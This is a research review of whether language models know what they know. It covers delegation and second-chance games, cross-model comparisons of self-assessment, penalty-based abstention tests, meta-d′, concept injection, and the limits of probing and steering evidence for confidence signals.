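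A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which is how closely the two are related after removing what other variables predict. These variables included the question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, a human difficulty rating. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

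Many of the 17 models had a significant positive correlation on at least one question set, but the highest was only 0.3, and few had one on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numeric answers more often, even though they were better than average at those.

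Correctness is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used the entropy of the model's baseline answer probabilities, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. A model cannot use these probabilities while choosing a token, because its final layer produces them. Ackerman infers that the decision depends on an earlier internal signal related to them.

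A simpler explanation is that the option to delegate shares probability with the answers, so the model is more likely to choose it when no answer has a high probability. To address this, one version of the game has the model first output only a decision to answer or delegate, then shows it the question again if it chooses to answer. The correlations were smaller in this version but generally remained.

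The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a baseline question again, with its earlier answer hidden, and the prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so in a control version the prompt says only that the earlier response was lost. The score compares the two:

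normalised lift = (change rate in game − change rate in control) ÷ (1 − change rate in control)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game has a lift of 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. The best models achieved only about half of the possible lift.

Models could also raise their score by guessing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Ackerman checked whether each model beat chance on questions it had got wrong, whether it tended to switch to the option that had been its second choice in the baseline test, and whether its entropy stayed the same. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

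These checks leave open an explanation that requires no self-knowledge. If the prompt says that the model's hidden earlier answer was wrong, the model might infer that the most obvious option is wrong, since most respondents would have chosen it, and pick the next most plausible one. To test this, researchers could tell the model that the hidden answer came from someone else. If the model avoided the same option just as often, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain its choice.

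### Knowing which questions are hard

Ackerman's controls for difficulty did not include how other language models performed on the same questions. Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison for 20 models on six benchmarks in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared with other models can explain.

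Two hypothetical models, A and B, both judge whether they can answer each of 100 questions by how hard the question looks. Because they share this signal, they always give the same judgement.

| Questions | Number | A is right | B is right | Both say they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A knows the answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B knows the answer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

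A's judgements match its own results on 90 of the 100 questions, but this is not good evidence of self-knowledge because they match B's results on 90 questions too. On the 20 questions where the models' results differ, A's judgements about itself are right only half the time, no better than guessing. If A had self-knowledge, it would predict success on the ten questions that only it can answer and failure on the ten that only B can answer. Its judgements would then match its own results on all 100 questions and B's on only 80.

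Moran and Whiting asked each model for one yes-or-no judgement per question. For SQuAD, a reading test, they removed the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it. Two models can rank questions in the same order and still disagree often if one says yes more readily. They therefore used tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each judgement comes from comparing a hidden graded signal with a threshold, and estimate how closely two models' hidden signals agree. On SQuAD, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these signals. The maths and coding benchmarks showed no comparably clear shared factor.

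They then tested whether the more confident of two models on a question was also more likely to get it right. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. Across pairs of models, τ averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on the OmniMath problems and 0.072 on MathBench, another maths test. A strong model that answers yes more often than a weak one will produce a positive τ even if neither model's confidence is related to which questions it can answer. Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

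On MathBench, reasoning models often solved the problem when the prompt asked only whether they could. The relationship appeared mainly in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model (median τ = 0.129) and was not significant in pairs of the same type. Moran and Whiting don't count solving the problem first as self-knowledge, because their definition rules out attempting it. A different definition could allow it, since trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it.

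In another analysis, the researchers excluded questions on which nearly all models agreed, keeping only those that 10–90% of models got right and 10–90% said they could answer. The table shows the correlation between a question's easiness on the models' shared confidence scale and its easiness on their shared performance scale, using judgements made before answering.

| Benchmark | All questions | Contested questions |
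|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| OmniMath | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Moran and Whiting overstate this result when they call it a collapse on all benchmarks, because some correlation remains on SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and SciCode. In a version of the MathBench test where models judged afterwards whether they could have succeeded without the extra context, the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34. Removing the easiest and hardest questions also narrows the range of difficulty, which tends to lower any correlation.

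The pairwise results are better evidence about individual models, but a single yes or no per question is a noisy measurement, and noise pushes τ towards zero. The experiments therefore make a large private signal in these judgements unlikely but do not rule out a small one. They also test only what models state, and a model could have a private signal that affects whether it delegates or abstains but not how it answers "Can you solve this?"

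Other comparisons between models also found little private knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. When the models saw only the questions, they were about equally good at predicting each other's success. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) used linear probes instead of stated judgements. For two of three models, probes trained on another model's activations predicted correctness on full sets of factual questions about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. However, results on full test sets may hide private knowledge, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong cannot reveal it.

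### Raising the penalty for errors

A model that uses its confidence sensibly should answer less often when mistakes cost more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a framework called RiskEval. The prompt offers one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducts λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer only when

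c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. They almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but only 19% of its decisions matched the best policy given that confidence. Following that policy would have raised its score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero. Telling it to use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

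By contrast, the four models tested by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose. Those models were given the threshold, whereas RiskEval deliberately requires models to work it out from the penalty. The RiskEval prompt also includes an instruction to provide the best answer, which may encourage models to respond, while the earlier prompt listed abstention as a numbered option. The two results are compatible if models can apply a threshold but rarely derive one. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same models the same questions, once with penalties and once with the equivalent thresholds.

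Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found that models do respond to risk in a different kind of task. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium chose between two labels for a sentence, such as positive or negative, and some prompts warned that one label carried a high risk. The models generally became less likely to choose that label. On every task, GPT-5's criterion differed by more than 1.2 standard deviations between prompts that warned about one label and prompts that warned about the other.

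In 23 of 27 comparisons, the warnings made no clear difference to the models' sensitivity, d′, which would have fallen if the models had switched some of their answers at random. For example, a model that labels 90% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones "positive" has a d′ of 2.56. If it then changed 30% of its "negative" answers to "positive" at random, those rates would rise to 93% and 37%, and d′ would fall to 1.81. The models therefore seem to have changed mainly the answers for which their evidence was weak. Because the warning named the label to avoid, the models did not have to derive a numerical threshold or choose not to answer.

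RiskEval is good evidence that models often fail to adopt a sensible policy for a stated penalty, but weak evidence about monitoring, which can work even when control fails.

### Separating self-assessment from skill

Confidence ratings are also hard to compare between models because a model's skill at the task affects how informative its ratings can be. Suppose an observer makes a two-way choice and bases its confidence on the same evidence, as in Fleming and Daw's first-order model. With a d′ of 1, an unbiased observer gets 69% of its choices right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right, and the AUROC is 0.80. Both observers use all their evidence when they rate their confidence, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from their performance on the task.

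A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed relationship between confidence and correctness. Researchers then compare it with the d′ for the task itself:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

Both observers in the example have an M-ratio of 1. A third observer gets 84% of its choices right, but its ratings have an AUROC of only 0.66. Its meta-d′ is about 1 and its d′ is 2, so its M-ratio is about 0.5. Its ratings are only as informative as those of an observer that is much worse at the task.

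Servajean and Servajean tested three models and found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed task performance (its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9), and AUROC and M-ratio did not always rank the ratings in the same order. For example, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging whether a sentence was spoken or written.

Simple agreement between self-assessments and results is even more misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer trivia questions and, in separate prompts, to say whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's judgements matched its results 90.7% of the time, but it would have scored 92.7% by always saying yes. Its figures imply that it claimed to know the answer to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.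 Park and colleagues calculated a d′ of only 0.68 from these two rates. This measure corrects for the bias towards saying yes but, unlike the M-ratio, not for task accuracy.

Meta-d′ assumes a choice between two responses, so *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) treats the M-ratio as undefined for open-ended questions and instead measures how much information confidence carries about correctness. This amount varied nearly twofold across four models and did not depend on their accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, but that result was largely due to a marking method biased by answer length. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to differently designed rating scales, and Servajean and Servajean note that the number of points on a scale can affect measured efficiency.

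None of these measures identifies where the confidence comes from. The ideal observer behind meta-d′ bases its confidence on the same evidence as its choice, so an M-ratio of 1 does not show that a model evaluates its answer separately. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 means the ratings draw on information beyond the evidence behind the choice. But that information could be available to anyone who reads the question, such as how hard it looks.

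### Behaviour that would indicate access to the model's own state

A model's self-assessment shows private information only if it improves on the best prediction an outsider could make from the question, the prompt and the model's past record. The simpler explanations make different predictions, so each needs its own test.

| Possible basis of the self-assessment | Behaviour that would count against it |
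|---|---|
| Public cues, such as topic or obscurity | Two equally accurate models each predict their own results better than the other's on questions where they differ |
| Habits from training, such as doubting any question about dates | Self-assessments change correctly when a model gains or loses particular facts, without training on how to assess them |
| Wording of the prompt | The result survives rewording, reordered options and a different way of responding |

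A model that fails such a test may still have access to its own state. An outside model that has the right answers can predict another model's mistakes very well, as Qwen did for Llama, so it may outperform even a model that has some private information.

Cues available to an outside observer can explain a model's success even when it is predicting its own internal processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted how strongly their internal processing favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B placed this strength in the correct one of three groups 48% of the time. A linear probe given only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. Gemma may have inspected its internal state, but it could have reached its accuracy without doing so.

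Some experiments come closer to ruling out these explanations. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, then used ordinary trivia questions to train it to recognise what it knew. Its self-assessments also improved for the invented facts, which it had not been trained to assess. The wording of a question about an invented fact doesn't show whether a particular model has learned the answer, so public difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Familiarity with the invented names might still explain the improvement, without the model evaluating any particular answer.

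The training method tries many small random changes to the model's weights and shifts the weights towards those that improve both its answers and its self-assessments. It raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B's self-assessments from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). This shows that, with training, models can report more about their knowledge than they normally do.

Models learn different things from such training depending on the question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy before answering. On topics left out of training, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed how concentrated its answer probabilities were (0.94) more closely than its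 accuracy (0.81). When it consistently favoured the same wrong answer, it predicted that it would be right.

The predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99) on arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics. Answer concentration is a fact about the model itself, so using it goes beyond judging public difficulty, but it is still a first-order signal and may be related to that difficulty.

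Researchers who read the evidence more favourably also point to advantages that models have over outsiders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much models' explanations of their answers helped predict their other behaviour. Qwen 3's explanations scored 34.2%, compared with 31.2% for explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The gain was small but appeared in every model family. It is evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they behave, though not necessarily of their confidence.

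Binder and colleagues found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. Singh and colleagues accept this as evidence of privileged access, but argue that a model could make such predictions by simulating its answer, without representing anything about the process that produces it. Their stricter standard for introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model represents a property of its own first-order states.

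Ackerman reaches a favourable conclusion by a weaker standard, which requires only that a model can detect an internal confidence signal and act on it. Models from several companies did this, even on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have trained them to assess. Servajean and Servajean set aside the question of genuine self-monitoring because, for many practical purposes, it matters only whether the ratings predict errors. They and Moran and Whiting can both be right, because a shared sense of difficulty helps decide which answers to check but is much less help in deciding which of two equally accurate models should answer.

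### Injected concepts

Concept injection, which Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models, avoids public cues by steering the model with a vector for a concept, such as bread, that the prompt does not reveal. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that a "thought" may be injected and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable trials, and it never did so in 30 trials without one. It named the right concept in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual but mostly makes up what it was. They consider this a form of introspection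 and compare the model to people who notice a change in their thinking and then invent an explanation.

However, with one setting that produced frequent detections, Qwen also said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains only part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injections in these trials too. When they could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no intervention, neither model reliably distinguished altered prompts from altered activations. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

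In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing when identifying which of ten positions had received an injected concept. Writing the concept's name at one of the positions instead of injecting the concept did not produce the same success.

These studies add evidence that changes to a model's internal state can affect what it reports about that state. They do not test confidence, and a simple mechanism could produce the same reports. For example, a model that reported an injection whenever an activation vector was unusually long would detect many injections without representing anything about its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must combine behavioural evidence with evidence of a separate second-order process inside the model. As a first step, they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective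 Awareness* (2026), which studies concept injection in Gemma 3 27B.

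## What probes and interventions can establish

Researchers can use probes and interventions to look inside a model for the self-assessment that behavioural tests cannot locate. To conclude that a model uses its confidence, they must support four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | Linear probes | A probe may read something the model ignores |
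| Changing it changes behaviour | Steering and patching | The change may carry other information too |
| The model uses it in ordinary runs | Removing it from intact runs, and measuring it in unsteered ones | Removal can do general damage, and backups can hide a real role |
| What the model uses is an assessment of its own answer | Changing the answer while keeping the question the same | Difficulty, familiarity or willingness to answer can look like self-assessment |

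### Information that a model ignores

The standard criticisms of probing date from 2020. One of them, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues), studied BERT, an earlier transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. A linear probe on BERT's final layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. The study then deleted the direction the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing. After 36 directions were removed, BERT predicted words as accurately as before (94.2% compared with 94.0%). The final prediction step evidently doesn't depend on phrase boundaries, though earlier layers may use them.

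Parts of speech gave the opposite result. Deleting the 585 directions that carried them cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. Because losing 585 of 768 directions would harm any model, the researchers also tried deleting 585 random ones, which cut accuracy to 56%. The gap between 12% and 56% is the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions and cut accuracy to 7%, but deleting as many random directions cut it to 12%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on the property.

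Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed how unused information gets into a network. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read tense from the networks with about 80% accuracy, nearly the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, probes could also detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

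A probe for correctness can likewise succeed by detecting a question's topic or the obscurity of a name, even if the model has never assessed its answer. The model also may not use the information a probe reads. In Gemma, confidence was readable at some positions where steering had no effect. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), models predict sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and the best strategy is to keep a running estimate of the current state. A probe could read this estimate accurately from OLMo-2-1B, but interventions on it failed, even when they patched the full residual stream vector.

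### What a steering vector carries

A steering vector built from two groups of examples contains everything that differs between them. If the high-confidence group more often leads to the answer "Yes", the vector will promote "Yes". It may also promote a confident tone or, as in the circularity objection to the abstention experiment, a general tendency to answer.

Changing the response format can rule out some explanations of what a confidence direction represents. Cheng and colleagues built three confidence directions from prompts that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high". In the middle-to-late layers, all three shifted ratings on the 0–9 scale about equally well, so the direction does not mainly push ratings towards particular digits. It could still represent tone rather than an estimate, since words it promotes, such as "flawless" and "questionable",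 fit both.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers, then steered the models to mention the hints in their reasoning. A vector that only made a hint more prominent would also increase mentions, but it would make the models follow the hint more often. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, steering raised mentions of one hint from 62% to 89% of responses, while the share of answers matching the hint rose only from 32% to 35%. A comparable test for confidence would check whether steering changes decisions as well as confident wording.

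A vector may also have a different effect from the one suggested by the label used to build it. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) examines LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Steering towards the side that a probe associated with correct answers made the model slightly less confident in its own answer, although the label suggests the opposite effect. The answer's probability fell by about 0.16% per unit of steering, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

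Even a vector with the intended effect may not be the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that a small push v changes the output by

change in logits ≈ strength × J × v

where J is a matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each activation. If some other vector w has no effect on the logits, so that J × w = 0, then v and v + w steer identically. Suppose activations have two coordinates and only the first affects the output. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, although they point 79 degrees apart.

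Across two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed its effect. Vectors built by two different methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed partly in opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54 in one case). But two vectors could have similar effects simply because both effects are small, so the experiments are less convincing than the algebra, which is still a good reason not to infer much from the angle between two steering vectors.

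### Effects that vary between inputs

Studies of steering often report average effects, which can hide large differences between inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering often worked on average, but it had little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. It was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun attributes the unreliability to using a single fixed vector for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way.

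Suppose that, on a set of 100 questions, steering makes a model decline 30 it would have answered and answer 10 it would have declined. The abstention rate rises by 20 percentage points, although 40 decisions have changed. Nguyen and colleagues saw this kind of offsetting in several settings. They also found that the size of the effect depended mainly on where they applied a vector, not on where they had built it. Across four types of hint, the effect was unrelated to how well a probe could predict whether the model would mention the hint. Four types is a small sample, but the result is another reason not to treat a good probe as a sign that steering will work.

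### Random directions and the ambiguity study

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change its output, so a steering effect needs to be compared with the effects of other vectors of the same length. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, made this comparison for a direction that represents ambiguity. This direction should be relevant to confidence because a model ought to be less sure of its answer when a question has several possible meanings.

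The researchers used pairs of sentences such as "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car", where the second removes an ambiguity in the first. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each sentence was ambiguous. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, the researchers subtracted the average activations for clear sentences from those for ambiguous ones.

This method could easily produce a vector that just promotes "Yes". To check, the researchers measured how far the model's preference for "Yes" moved between subtracting the vector and adding it, then calculated

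selectivity = average shift for ambiguous sentences − average shift for clear sentences

A vector that raised the preference for "Yes" equally everywhere would have zero selectivity. The ambiguity vectors had positive selectivity in the lower-middle layers, although the researchers describe the effect as weak.

They then tested whether steering with these vectors improved the calibration of answer probabilities and stated ratings, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the vectors with 20 random directions and a direction for positive or negative sentiment. Steering generally had little effect. The ambiguity vector beat most of the random directions in some settings, but not consistently across datasets or ways of measuring confidence. Without the random directions, the successful settings might have looked like evidence that the model's representation of ambiguity controls its confidence.

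The researchers also developed a training method, DART, that discourages changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions:

loss = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ × (size of the change outside the ambiguity directions)²

λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the restriction is strongest on questions the model already answers correctly and with confidence. The controls were one version trained without the restriction and another trained with a random subspace (a random set of directions) in place of the ambiguity directions. The table shows results on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of which have several readings. Calibration error here is a smoothed form of ECE that does not depend on a choice of bins.

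| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering with an ambiguity vector | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with a random subspace | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Training with a random subspace achieved 90% of the improvement that DART achieved with the ambiguity directions, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved 92%, so most of the gain came from training on the task. The ambiguity directions added a smaller gain, and Nikas and colleagues report that these directions also outperformed random subspaces on the other datasets. But the three training methods scored almost the same on AmbigQA on a measure of how useful the confidence scores are for making decisions (0.774 to 0.778, up from 0.540). The researchers caution that DART's success does not show they have found the model's representation of ambiguity.

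### Natural use and induced effects

An intervention can control a behaviour through a route the model rarely or never takes by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation. They prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered run. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, and each produces one vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost certainly matches none of them.

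The theorem concerns exact matches between steered and natural activations, so it applies even when steering is too weak to affect the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close the two come, which matters more for interpreting these experiments. They show that successful steering alone is not evidence of how a model ordinarily works, but not that any particular experiment was unnatural.

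The size of a steering push is easiest to judge against natural variation along the same direction. Suppose activations have a length of 100, and their components along a confidence direction vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2. Steering at 6% of the activation's length, the maximum in the Gemma 3 abstention experiment, would then move the activation by three standard deviations. Steering at 100%, the maximum in the backtracking experiments, would move it by 50 standard deviations. Nikas and colleagues went up to 200%, which worked best for probability-based confidence in Llama 3.3 70B on all three datasets.

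Comparing whole vectors can miss this problem. In the same example, a push of 6 at right angles to the activation leaves a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used cosine similarity to argue that their interventions stayed within the natural range, but it can be high even when the activation is extreme along the one direction that matters.

Cheng and colleagues compared steered confidence ratings with the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the model's unsteered ratings. This checks only the output, and unnatural activations could still produce an ordinary rating. Their measurements of unsteered traces are better evidence that the model uses the confidence direction without intervention. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the model's position along that direction correlated with whether it was about to stop (0.36 in Olmo and 0.58 in Qwen),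 while its stated ratings hardly did (0.09 and −0.03). But something else could influence both the position and the decision to stop.

Removing a signal from an otherwise normal run is a more direct test. When Ferrando and colleagues did this by preventing Gemma 2 from writing along its unknown-entity direction, the model refused less often. The ablations in the confidence-rating experiments were less specific because they replaced the whole activation, which also removed information about the question and answer.

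### Whether the signal assesses an answer

In ordinary runs, a model might use a signal that is not an assessment of its answer. For example, a question's ambiguity is a good reason for low confidence, but it is the same whichever answer the model gives.

In their abstention experiment on Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues could separate right answers from wrong ones at the pre-answer position with an AUROC of only 0.59. After they accounted for log-probability and stated confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51), although the activations as a whole still predicted it well. They conclude that abstention depends on internal confidence and not on privileged access to the truth. Like Kumaran's later results, these findings are consistent with either a poor assessment of the answer or a general readiness to commit.

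### A stronger test

A more convincing experiment would build a confidence direction in one task and test it in another. Researchers could take the direction from ratings of trivia answers, using only correct answers and prompts that never mention abstention. They would choose the layer and strength using separate questions, then apply the direction when the model chooses whether to answer or abstain. The two tasks should share no response tokens, so that promoting a particular word could not explain the transfer. Cheng and colleagues came closest to this design with their transfer from ratings to backtracking, but they did not test random directions or the effect of removing the confidence direction.

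The random directions should match the confidence direction in more than length. Activations barely vary along most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so random directions are easy to outperform. Shuffling the high and low labels before averaging would give fairer controls. Using more controls also makes a false positive less likely. A useless direction has a 1 in 21 chance of outperforming all 20 equally useless controls, and a 1 in 100 chance of outperforming all 99.

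To test whether the confidence direction is necessary for abstention, researchers would set the component along it to its average in unsteered runs. They would do this at every position from the answer onwards, so that copies of the signal at other positions could not replace it. They would then check whether abstention still depended on confidence, which is more informative than whether the overall abstention rate had changed, and repeat the test with the matched random directions. Varying the answer while keeping the question fixed would show whether the signal depends on the answer or only on the question.

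Finally, researchers would measure how much activations vary along the direction in ordinary runs and keep the steering within that range. If steering by one standard deviation changed the abstention rate by 20 percentage points, natural variation along the direction could explain much of the model's behaviour. If it changed the rate by only one point, the direction would probably play a small part in ordinary decisions, even if steering 50 times as strongly could make the model decline every question.
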